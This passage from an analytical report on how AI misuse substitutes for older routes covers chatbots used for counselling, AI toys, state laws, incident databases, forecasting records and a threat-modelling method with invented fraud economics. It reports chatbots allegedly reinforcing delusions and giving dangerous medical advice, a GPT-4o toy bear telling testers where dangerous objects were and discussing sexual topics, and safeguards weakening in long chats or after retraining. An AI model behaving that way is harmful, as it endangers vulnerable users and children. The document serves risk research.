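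OpenAI also reported that the responses had improved. In its automated tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 scored 91 per cent for following the company's guidelines, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. The score for emotional reliance rose from 50 to 97 per cent. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o also found fewer undesirable answers from the new model, although they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. None of these results measure what happened to the people who received the answers.

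### What the chatbot replaced

Whether a chatbot helps or harms someone depends on what that person would have done without it. For a group of users, the average effect is:

$$\text{average effect} = \sum_j s_j\,(C - A_j)$$

Here *s* is the share of users who would otherwise have turned to alternative *j*, *C* is how much they improve with the chatbot, and *A* is how much they would have with the alternative. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the chatbot improves everyone's mood by 2 points.

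| Without the chatbot | Improvement without it | Difference the chatbot makes | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician | 6 | −4 | 10% | 30% |
| A friend | 3 | −1 | 20% | 30% |
| A web search | 1 | +1 | 30% | 20% |
| Nothing | 0 | +2 | 40% | 20% |
| Average effect | | | +0.5 | −0.9 |

The same chatbot leaves the first group better off and the second worse off. An average can also hide a catastrophe for one person among small benefits to thousands.

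The real shares are hard to find, but the English study that Sandle reports suggests that young people mostly use chatbots in addition to conventional help. In the United States, a survey researcher quoted in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) said that chatbots may help to fill the gap left by a shortage of clinicians, if the advice is sound. Where waiting lists are months long, the realistic alternative to a chatbot for many people is a friend, a search engine or no help at all.

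Some people seem to have used a chatbot in place of a doctor. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a serious blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim by the parents of a woman who died after, they say, ChatGPT advised her on reducing her medication. No court has ruled on either claim. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find them helpful, but people who are putting off a visit to the doctor may also find the advice helpful until they have an emergency.

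Unlike a web search, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and adapt its advice to the person. Search results may contain a false belief, but a chatbot can also agree with it for hours and encourage each new detail. This matters most for people who are losing touch with reality, and several of the plaintiffs in California allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions.

A chatbot can also complement human help, for example when someone uses it to work out what to say to a therapist. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage this kind of use. In one of the company's example answers, the chatbot tells a user who prefers AI to people that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace it.

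### What trials have compared

Experimental results differ partly because studies compare chatbots with different alternatives. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. About half used Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment, for four weeks, while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, significantly more than on the waiting list. This is good evidence that a carefully built chatbot can be better than no treatment, but weaker evidence about general assistants, because clinicians had shaped Therabot's responses and staff were monitoring its conversations.

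De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. But they measured how people felt shortly afterwards, over a week at most, and friendships take longer than that to develop or to fade from neglect.

The best-known study of heavy use is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. It randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Some typed and others spoke to one of two voices, and some discussed personal matters while others did not. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people.

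That result doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness, though it is often taken to. The researchers let participants choose how long to talk, and those whose month was going badly may have talked more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show how they would have fared without it. The conditions the researchers did assign had small and mixed effects. People told to discuss personal matters became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they tended to be less emotionally dependent.

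A trial of 981 people is too small to detect the harms described in the lawsuits. Even if no participant came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or 2.4 million of 800 million users. Lawyers can read every message in a conversation that ended in a death, but they cannot tell from the messages whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. People whom a chatbot helped through a bad night do not sue, so court records contain almost no evidence of benefit.

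Companies could learn more by introducing safeguards to randomly chosen users first. In February 2026 OpenAI was planning a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support. If a random half of those who signed up got it a few months before the others, researchers could compare how the two groups fared. This would test the safeguard rather than the chatbot as a whole, but the company's decision is whether to introduce the safeguard.

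### Chatbots inside toys

Some children use a general model without knowing it, because it is built into a toy. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the US consumer group PIRG tested several toys with chatbots. One was FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, which ran by default on GPT-4o, the same model that adults had been using in ChatGPT. Kumma told testers where to find dangerous objects around the house. When a tester raised a sexual topic, it discussed the topic in detail and brought up other sexual topics. The other toys were more cautious, although PIRG found that safeguards tended to weaken in longer conversations.

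FoloToy took its products off sale after the report and began a safety review. OpenAI suspended the company's access for breaking its rules. The bear was back on sale before the end of November 2025, and FoloToy said it had strengthened the safeguards.

PIRG tested only a few toys, and the testers were adults who deliberately raised difficult subjects, so the results show what the bear could say but not how often a child would hear it. Still, a small child may well ask where the matches are. Putting the chatbot in a toy also removed protections that adult products usually have. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, but a teddy bear has no sign-up page that asks for the user's age, and a parent may have no idea which model is inside. Ordinary toy-safety checks, which look for hazards such as small parts and toxic chemicals, would not have caught the problem either.

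### Laws that look at use

An Illinois law of August 2025 bars anyone from providing or advertising therapy by AI without a licensed professional. Whether the law applies depends largely on what a company offers. It clearly covers an app sold as a therapist, but it may not cover a general assistant whose maker never mentions therapy, even if a user talks to it every night about depression.

New York and California went further and defined the risk by what a chatbot does. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. On a plain reading, that could include ChatGPT, however its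 maker describes it. California exempts some products, such as customer-service bots and simple voice assistants.

Both states require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. California also requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. A company that never checks ages may know of very few minors and so have few users to remind.

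OpenAI has made similar changes to a product that it still sells as a general assistant. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, with safety notifications to parents. In May 2026 it described a method that uses short "safety summaries" of earlier context to spot risks of self-harm or harm to others that become clear only over time. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries.

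Character.AI responded more drastically, ending open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Displacement research needs blocks with a clear date like this one, but the company could see only that the teenagers had left. Some may have gone back to their friends, and others may have opened ChatGPT. From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those reports also won't show where else users would have gone for help, unless someone asks them.

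## What the cases share and why forecasters missed

Two of the seven cases so far come from outside AI. Nobody had made a dated forecast about these two, so the second column of the table gives the route that someone blocked instead.

| Case | Route expected or blocked | Route people took | What made it cheaper or easier | Complement that mattered | Kind of miss | Evidence of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
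| Hijacking | Guns carried onto planes | Other hostage-taking, assassinations | Screening made hijacking harder by comparison | A weapon on board | Not a forecast | Measured, roughly |
| OxyContin | Crushed pills | Heroin, then fentanyl | Cheap heroin, delivered to the buyer | Local dealers | Not a forecast | Measured |
| Influence campaigns | Mass-produced text | Front organisations, real news outlets | Existing know-how, better English from AI | Credibility and readers | Too little weight | Inferred |
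| Election fakes | Hidden, hostile deepfakes | Cheap fakes, then openly sponsored AI ads | Simple editing, then better video tools | Airtime and followers | Early, and wrong about the users | Inferred from counts |
| Sexual images | Deepfakes of politicians' speeches | Nudify apps, then Grok | 31-cent images, then a free reply | Photographs and an audience | Too little weight | Measured once, weakly |
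| Cybercrime | Criminal chatbots for beginners | Ready-made scripts, then packaged AI frameworks | Free scripts, then cheap open models | Hacking tools and a way to get paid | Early, and wrong about the product | Inferred |
| Company and counselling | Apps sold for mental health | General chatbots | No new app, fee or appointment | A chatbot people already used | Too little weight | Mostly unmeasured |

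### Blocked routes and ignored ones

Hijacking and OxyContin are the only clear cases of displacement after a block, and the only two in which researchers measured substitution with much success. The nearest equivalent among the AI cases is the study of forums after MrDeepfakes closed.

Most of the AI cases look more like initial choice. Nobody took text generators away from propagandists or video tools away from campaign staff, yet many preferred methods they already knew. The estimates for heroin and hijacking are therefore a poor guide to how often people will ignore a new tool. They are more useful for predicting what happens when a company withdraws a tool people already use, as X partly did with Grok.

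Sexual images are also unusual because people who worried about deepfakes had identified the right tool, but many were preparing for a different harm. A threat model that listed every way to fake a politician's speech would not have helped a schoolgirl whose classmates could turn her photograph into a sexual image.

The main similarity among the AI cases is the importance of complements. Propagandists lacked a credible outlet and beginners on the crime forums lacked skill, whereas X already had the photographs and the audience. Cybercrime in 2026 seems to fit too, because the packaged frameworks supplied some of the missing skill. But the models had also improved by then, and we can't tell from one case which change mattered more.

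### What developers write down

If developers overlook misuse, their documents should show it. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards, or short descriptions of AI models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact copies of others. Nearly 53,000 still had the site's blank template. After removing the repeats, the researchers were left with 2,863 distinct risks.

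They compared the developers' risks with two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository lists 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The AI Incident Database, which gathers news reports of harm involving AI, had 869 incidents by January 2025.

| Subject | Developers' cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
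| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 per cent of incidents, almost four times the share that developers gave to malicious use of every kind. Developers wrote mainly about bias (44 per cent) and technical failures (37 per cent). Those two subjects accounted for about half of the incidents, so the developers' concerns were justified, but they left out much of the harm that people cause with a working model.

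Even when developers mentioned a relevant risk, they often described only the model. One developer warned in a model card that its text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces". A reader would have to work out who might want realistic faces and whether those people already had another way to get them.

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have a blind spot for malicious use, but the evidence is much stronger for developers. People categorised the researchers' risks, while a language model, GPT-4o, categorised the incidents. When the team tested GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it classed 32 risks as malicious use that people had put in other categories. If it did the same with incidents, that could explain much of the five-point gap between researchers and incidents, but not the 18-point gap between developers and incidents.

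A risk's share of the list also doesn't show how likely developers think it is. A developer who mentions fraud once and describes bias in ten different ways may still think fraud more likely. Many of the people who post models on Hugging Face adapt someone else's model in their spare time, so their model cards are weak evidence of what staff at large AI companies think.

### How the recorded incidents happened

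Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, read reports of 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, sound or video. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, or 40 per cent. The share is higher than in the previous study partly because Li and colleagues left out older kinds of AI, such as facial recognition and driver assistance.

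They classed only six incidents as "unanticipated use", meaning the developer had failed to foresee a plausible use of the system. The true number is probably higher, because news reports rarely reveal what a developer expected. Still, the low count suggests that most misuse was of a foreseeable kind, and that forecasters more often underestimated a route to harm than overlooked it.

Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the subject of a deepfake. A developer who considers only what might happen to customers would miss these harms. Company and counselling is the exception among the five AI cases, because the user is usually the person at risk.

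A third study, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes six mechanisms. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: failures of the AI, failures of the people supervising it, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used. For example, Starbucks introduced scheduling software that matched staffing to expected customer numbers and left workers with erratic hours and incomes.

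In a random sample of 200 incidents, AI failures contributed to 89. Another 48 involved either misuse or a system designed for harm, but there was not enough information to determine which. This is a serious gap for studying substitution, because researchers cannot tell whether people used a mainstream product or a specialist one such as a nudify app.

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is. He bases this on many examples of harm from simple, single-purpose systems, not on a calculated correlation. The conclusion was reasonable in October 2025, but the rise in AI-assisted attacks a year later makes it less convincing for cybercrime.

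Although these studies can show which AI harms developers neglect, the databases accept only incidents that involve AI, which excludes cheap fakes, for example. The studies therefore cannot show how often people cause the same harm without AI, or test the wider claim that people switch to older methods of causing harm.

### Forecasts that did well

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) listed 19 kinds of misuse they thought AI might make possible within about five years. They expected people to use synthetic speech for impersonation. They also thought AI might let criminals write convincing personal messages in languages they did not speak, and might make it easier for politicians to deny genuine recordings. Help with language turned out to be one of AI's main benefits to the Iranian operators and Indian campaign teams.

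They were also right about automated hacking, though its timing was harder to predict. They cited a survey in which 62 per cent of people at a security conference expected attackers to use AI within a year. A few isolated attacks may have met that description, but the marked rise that Britain's cyber agency reported came more than eight years after the forecast.

None of the 19 items concerned sexual images, although people were already making them with face-swapping software. The forecast also left out emotional dependence on chatbots, but that was because it covered only deliberate harm.

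Brundage and colleagues warned that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might never happen even if they became technically possible. They deserve credit for that caution, but it makes their record hard to score. They gave no probabilities, so a scenario that never happened would not count against them.

Caldwell and colleagues (2020), in *AI-enabled future crime*, did rank their predictions. In February 2019 they brought together 31 people from universities, government, the police and business for two days. Small groups compared possible crimes on four measures, and the researchers combined the results for 18 kinds of crime:

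$$\text{score} = \min(a + d,\; h + p)$$

Here *a* is how easily criminals could carry out the crime, *d* is how hard it would be to defeat, *h* is the harm to victims and *p* is the benefit to the criminal. The score is the lower of *a* + *d* and *h* + *p*, so a crime can't rank highly just because it is easy or just because it would be terrible. If *a* + *d* is 3 and *h* + *p* is 1, the crime scores 1.

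The Police Foundation's *AI enabled future crime* (2020) reports on a workshop that ranked audio and video impersonation as the top threat and also ranked the use of driverless vehicles in terrorist attacks highly. The workshop looked up to 15 years ahead, so it is too early to call the driverless vehicle forecast wrong.

The formula has no term for the criminal's alternatives. Suppose a scammer makes $1,000 a day calling people with cloned voices and $950 calling them in an ordinary voice. The workshop could fairly have rated the cloned-voice scam as very profitable, although cloning adds only $50 a day. The ranking was therefore better suited to predicting which crimes would be serious than how much AI would add to them.

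In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) came closest to predicting the harms of using AI for company and counselling. They expected general assistants to serve as counsellors and companions, and warned of loneliness and unhealthy dependence. The idea was not new, since companion apps already existed, but they applied it to general assistants, which regulators were largely overlooking. Most of them worked at Google, which was building such assistants, so people inside the industry had access to the warning.

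### Impersonation fraud in official figures

The prediction about impersonation is a good one to check because several people made it and governments count fraud. Techdirt's *Get Ready for Deepfakes to be Used in Financial Scams* (2020) suggested that deepfakes might feature in the next big financial crime. In 2025, Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The bureau separated out complaints that referred to AI for the first time, and counted 22,364, with losses of $893 million.

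The table combines the FBI's totals with the breakdown in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. In business email compromise, criminals typically pose as a manager or supplier to divert a payment.

| Kind of fraud | All losses, 2025 | Losses linked to AI | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | Over $30 million | 1% |
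| Romance | $929 million | Over $19 million | 2% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4% |

Criminals used AI to impersonate people, and victims lost a great deal of money, so the forecasters were right about the basic risk. But the best-known version, in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million, or less than 1 per cent of the AI-linked losses. Over 70 per cent came from investment fraud, some of which used deepfakes, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

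Old-fashioned impersonation also remained profitable. People posing as government officials took $798 million, and a caller can do that without copying anyone's voice. The FBI reports that gangs in South-East Asia use trafficked people as forced labour to run many cryptocurrency investment scams. A gang that does not pay its workers has less to gain from replacing them with a chatbot, which may be one reason AI's recorded share is still small.

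The 4 per cent is a rough figure. The FBI counted a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentioned AI, and a person deceived by a perfect voice clone may never suspect one. The bureau says the total may be too low. The count may also include schemes that didn't use AI. PPC Land describes the category as schemes "referencing AI", which might include a fake investment fund that merely advertised an AI trading program. The figures cover only one year, so they can't show how fast the share is growing.

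### Why forecasters gave the wrong routes so much weight

A vivid name can fix attention on one version of a problem. Daepp and colleagues make a good case that the word "deepfake" did this in Taiwan and India. Names like WormGPT may have done the same for cybercrime. The evidence is suggestive at best, since nobody compared forecasters who had heard the word with those who had not. A name can also help people organise a response.

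There is better evidence that forecasters based their expectations on past cases, as OpenAI did when it capped the length of GPT-3's output. But the routes they underrated also had precedents, such as front organisations, recut videos and pasted-together sexual images. Forecasters probably went wrong by starting from past uses of the most similar technology. The history of each harm, whatever the method used, would have been a better guide.

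Forecasters also mistakenly treated a successful demonstration as evidence that people would adopt the method. This explains the errors about cybercrime up to 2025 well, but not those about Grok or counselling, where far more people adopted the tool than most forecasters expected. In each case, forecasters had not compared the tool with what its likely users were already doing.

Forecasters probably missed these harms mainly because their lists of risks were long and unranked. Almost every route in the table was on somebody's list before it became common, including misleading articles, spam, emotional reliance and the undressing of women by Grok. A company cannot prepare equally for 967 risks, and without a ranking its staff will tend to choose the ones they find familiar or alarming. The first choice of Caldwell and colleagues' workshop was a good one, which is slight evidence that ranking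 helps.

Forecasters also sometimes defined their subject too narrowly. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out unintended harm, and regulators focused on products sold for mental health. Better estimates of likelihood would not have corrected either omission, because the route to harm fell outside what they set out to estimate.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A warning can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose experts predict 100 hostile deepfakes in an election and fact-checkers find 20. The count alone does not show whether preparations prevented the other 80 or the prediction was five times too high.

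This objection is strongest for election fakes and cybercrime, where there is some evidence that preparations or safeguards helped. It is weaker for text generators, because no wave of machine-written propaganda followed the full release of GPT-2, though that model was unreliable. The objection does not apply to Grok, because abuse surged despite the warnings.

Checking how people use open-weight models can help show whether a predicted harm was prevented or the forecast was wrong. Researchers could also compare countries with and without new laws.

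### Cases chosen because they missed

This report includes the five AI cases because something unexpected happened in each, so they cannot show how often forecasts go wrong. A fairer sample would also include voice cloning in fraud, where the forecast was largely right, and the many predictions that came true without attracting attention.

To estimate a rate, researchers would need to score every item in a complete list of predictions made at one time, using rules fixed in advance. Brundage and colleagues' 19 items would be a reasonable start, though someone would first have to decide what counts as success for each. Until then, the cases support the weaker claim that forecasts fail through substitution often enough that forecasters ought to check for it.

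### What journalists notice

The incident data also have a selection problem, because all three studies drew on the AI Incident Database, which depends on press coverage. Li and colleagues, who also used a second database, warn that sensational subjects such as deepfakes may be over-reported. Because the studies share a source, they are not independent of one another.

Their counts show the difficulty. They recorded political manipulation or interference 95 times and sexualisation 46 times, which makes the political problem look twice as large. Yet nearly all the deepfake videos that Deeptrace found were pornography, and Grok alone published millions of sexualised images in early 2026. A database organised by news events could record all of those images as a single incident.

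Slow harms are even harder to see, because the databases define an incident as a single event. Li and colleagues recorded one case of over-reliance and one of addiction among 499 incidents. When someone grows lonelier over a year of talking to a chatbot, there is no single event for a journalist to report. The low share of over-reliance among incidents is therefore weak evidence that researchers worry about it too much.

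Press coverage can also make forecasts look better than they were. If a word like "deepfake" makes forecasters think of political deception, it probably has the same effect on reporters, who will then find more of what the forecasters predicted. Police complaints, hospital records and surveys of victims are also biased, but they depend less on what makes a good story.

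## Building a threat model that includes substitutes

Many of the forecasters who missed a route to harm had started with a tool and asked what people might do with it. Someone building a threat model that includes substitutes starts with the harm and works back to the tools, in five steps:

1. Name the harm as an outcome, without mentioning a tool.
2. List the routes to it, with and without AI.
3. Estimate each route's full cost and its capacity, or how much of it people could do in a week or a year.
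4. List each route's complements.
5. Predict where people would go if one route closed.

Researchers have published methods for most of these steps, though usually for a narrower purpose than comparing every route to a harm.

### Naming the harm and finding a baseline

"Voice-cloning fraud" is a poor name for a harm because it specifies the method. "Tricking someone into sending money by posing as a person they trust" also covers an ordinary phone call or a forged email. "Fraud" alone would be too broad. A man who pretends to be people's grandson can't easily switch to falsifying company accounts, so the two are not substitutes for him.

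The analyst also needs a baseline for how much of this harm people already cause without the new tool. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds its marginal-risk framework for open-weight models around such a baseline. The analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then estimates the risk without open models and the strength of existing defences. After that, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and writes down the remaining assumptions.

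Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six were incomplete. Those six could not establish on their own that open models had made anything worse, though they were not necessarily wrong.

They also assessed marginal risk in two cases. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent. People could already make such images in Photoshop, but they could now adapt an open model to depict a particular person and share that model with others who had no skill. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used similar tools for years and defenders could use AI too.

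The low rating for software flaws dates from February 2024, when there were no known cases of criminals successfully automating such searches with open models. The assessment states what the rating depended on, including an assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. That assumption looks much weaker now that AI models can break into a well-defended simulated network by themselves. Because the assumption was written down, a later reader can see which part of the assessment to redo.

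*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison at the time of release cannot establish how much harm an open model will do later, partly because users can retrain it in ways that weaken its safeguards. It recommends explicit triggers for a new evaluation. It also reports that most evaluators still don't measure models systematically against a baseline. In a threat model that includes substitutes, a sensible trigger would be a large change in the price or quality of any route on the list, including routes that don't use AI.

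### Listing the routes

An analyst cannot list every conceivable route. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) counts 560 possible combinations of attacker type, target and method for cyberattacks. It favours combinations that have often occurred and removes unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems, but includes a few novel elements for variety. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) ends up with nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments.

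They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, and that rule would have to change here. It makes sense for measuring what AI adds to cyberattacks, but it excludes the routes people take when AI doesn't help them. In a threat model for elections, it would exclude slowed-down videos.

Their way of combining techniques is more useful. In an AND relation, the attacker needs every technique to work. In an OR relation, the attacker can try them all and needs only one to work. In a CHOICE relation, the attacker can try only one. Suppose two techniques work 30 and 20 per cent of the time, independently, and an attacker with a choice picks the better one.

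| Relation | Chance of success with both available | Chance after someone blocks the better one |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 6% | 0% |
| OR | 44% | 20% |
| CHOICE | 30% | 20% |

AND techniques are complements, so blocking either one stops the attack. OR and CHOICE techniques are substitutes, so an attacker blocked from using one can still use the other. An analyst who mistakes a CHOICE for an AND will expect a safeguard to stop attacks when it only makes them less likely to succeed.

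### What each route costs

The closest published method for assessing the resources an attack takes comes from Google DeepMind. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that stages that used to take a lot of time, money or skill will take far less. They started from more than 12,000 recorded cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and denial of service (flooding a website with traffic until it fails).

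Experts then estimated the relative cost of each stage in past attacks, which helped the team find the bottlenecks. The team tested a model on tasks that matched those bottlenecks. It aims to give each model a "cost differential score" that measures how much cheaper the model could make attacks.

Concentrating on bottlenecks is sensible. If choosing a target takes 10 per cent of an attack's cost and breaking in takes 60 per cent, an AI that chooses targets for free saves the attacker less than one that halves the cost of breaking in.

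Rodriguez and colleagues compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. A known weakness of such baskets is that shoppers buy different things when prices change. Suppose two kinds of attack bring in the same money and cost $100 each, and AI cuts the cost of one to $20. The average cost across the basket falls by 40 per cent, but an attacker who switches entirely to the cheaper attack saves 80 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and plan to keep updating their basket. A threat model should also predict these switches, because an update records them after they have happened.

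### Three ways to run the same fraud

The following example is invented. A gang poses as its victims' relatives and gains $5,000 each time someone pays. It has the staff to use one method at a time. It could hold live video calls with a faked face, make phone calls with a cloned voice, or send text messages written by a chatbot. Its weekly profit is:

$$\text{profit} = n\,(pG - c)$$

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that each one succeeds, *G* is the gain from a success and *c* is the cost of an attempt.

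| Route | Attempts a week | Cost of each | Success rate | Victims a week | Takings | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live video | 10 | $200 | 2% | 0.2 | $1,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| Voice | 500 | $5 | 0.4% | 2 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Text | 100,000 | $0.10 | 0.01% | 10 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

Live video is the most impressive of the three routes, but it is the one the gang is least likely to choose. A laboratory that tested only how often people believed each fake would rank the three in reverse order of likely use.

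To rank the routes correctly, the analyst has to estimate the gang's capacity as well as its cost per attempt. After costs, an average voice call earns $15 and an average text message earns 40 cents. But the gang can send 200 messages in the time it takes to make one call, so texting earns $80 in that time.

The ranking also depends on the victims. Live video would break even if the cost of a call fell to $100 or the gain from a successful call rose to $10,000. If the victim is a company treasurer who could transfer $500,000, a 2 per cent chance of success makes each $200 call worth $10,000 on average. A bank should therefore rank these routes differently for corporate customers and pensioners.

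### When to stop adding routes

Even if substitutes are endless, the analyst can stop comparing them when another route would not change the decision.

The list should include every route people already use on a large scale, the easiest alternative for each kind of user, and any alternative that would be much more harmful than the route under study. Other routes belong on it only if they could plausibly draw people away from one of these.

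Suppose a colleague suggests that the gang might post letters. It could send 1,000 a week at $2 each, and perhaps 0.03 per cent would succeed, which would lose the gang $500 a week. Even if the success rate were twice as high, the weekly profit would be only $1,000, far less than from voice or text, so letters can stay off the list unless someone closes both of those routes.

A stopping rule cannot help an analyst find a route that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their framework, which covers known risks but not "unknown unknowns". The best protection against missing such a route is to use incident reports and consult people who know the existing trade, and both work better if the analyst reopens the list regularly.

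### Replacing guesses with ranges

A more serious objection is that the costs and success rates are often guesses. The analyst should therefore give a low, a best and a high estimate for each. Murray and colleagues ask every expert for these three values and for their confidence that the true value lies within the range. The experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons, and then revise their estimates. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from the resulting ranges many times, and the spread of results shows how uncertain the total is.

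The same approach works on a small scale with the invented gang. The table shows the gang's weekly profit at different success rates, with everything else held constant.

| Route | Low estimate | Best estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live video | −$1,750 (0.5%) | −$1,000 (2%) | $2,000 (8%) |
| Voice | $0 (0.1%) | $7,500 (0.4%) | $22,500 (1%) |
| Text | $0 (0.002%) | $40,000 (0.01%) | $240,000 (0.05%) |

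Live video's low ranking is fairly secure. Even at its high estimate, it ranks above voice only if fewer than about 0.18 per cent of voice calls succeed. The order of voice and text is less certain. If voice performs as expected, it overtakes text once text's success rate falls below 0.0035 per cent, about a third of the best estimate. An analyst with time to investigate only one number should therefore choose the success rate of text messages rather than the exact price of a fake video call.

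Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert would notice bad numbers. Before sending 12 probabilities to a cybersecurity reviewer, they falsified three, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but the result suggests that specialists can at least reject some poor guesses.

Quantities are harder to estimate. In Murray and colleagues' cyber study, nine experts disagreed much more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chance of success. This is a problem for predicting substitution, because the ranking of the invented frauds depended on capacity, which is a quantity. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. Comparisons between routes are safer when the gap is as large as the one between text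 and live video.

### Complements and limits to growth

A route can be profitable for one gang and still never become common. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs to explain why some new crimes grow and others don't. Hughes and colleagues summarise the model as six stages, which the table applies to the text-message fraud.

| Stage | What it could mean for the fraud |
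|---|---|
| Preconditions | People can send money instantly by phone |
| Barriers to entry | The gang needs phone numbers and a believable story |
| Ways to scale up | Software sends the messages automatically |
| Bottlenecks | Someone has to answer replies and collect the money |
| Weak or absent defenders | Banks do not question the payments |
| Saturation | Victims grow wary, and rival gangs contact the same people |

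Working through the stages can change where an analyst expects AI to matter. Suppose the gang only has enough staff to answer half the replies. It finds five victims a week instead of ten, and its profit falls from $40,000 to $15,000. A chatbot that handled the remaining replies would bring in another $25,000, before its own cost. The gang could copy its first message from an old template, so it has less need for AI there, even though writing that message is the more obvious use.

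The model also helps explain why criminals rarely persist with a promising tool that does not yet pay. As the researchers point out on the computer security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, criminals cannot raise venture capital, so they have to fund new projects from their profits. The invented gang is unlikely to lose $1,000 a week on live video while it waits for the technology to improve. A government-backed group could afford that loss, so it may adopt an expensive route years before ordinary criminals do.

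Complements matter most to a defender when several routes share them. All three frauds depend on getting the payment out of the victim's bank. If banks stopped half the payments, the average gain would fall to $2,500, and the weekly profit would be $15,000 from text and $2,500 from voice. If they stopped four payments in five, text would break even and the other two would lose money. The gang could not avoid this by changing how it contacts people, but it might look for another way to take payment, as the nudify sites did with cryptocurrency.

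*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls such things "AI-complementing capabilities" and recommends considering restrictions on them as well as on AI models. For example, a social network could check identity documents or charge a small subscription to make it harder for influence campaigns to get authentic-looking accounts. Either measure would also obstruct campaigns that write all their posts without AI.

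### Where people go when a route closes

To predict a switch, the analyst removes the blocked route from the comparison and looks at what each kind of user would then prefer. If an AI company closed the text route, the invented gang would move to voice. An amateur using the same chatbot might be too nervous to speak to victims and give up. The analyst should weight these groups by the harm they cause. If gangs cause 70 per cent of the harm and all of them switch, while amateurs cause the rest and only 10 per cent of their activity moves, the overall share that moves is 73 per cent.

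The net harm avoided is then:

$$\text{net harm avoided} = B\,(1 - dh)$$

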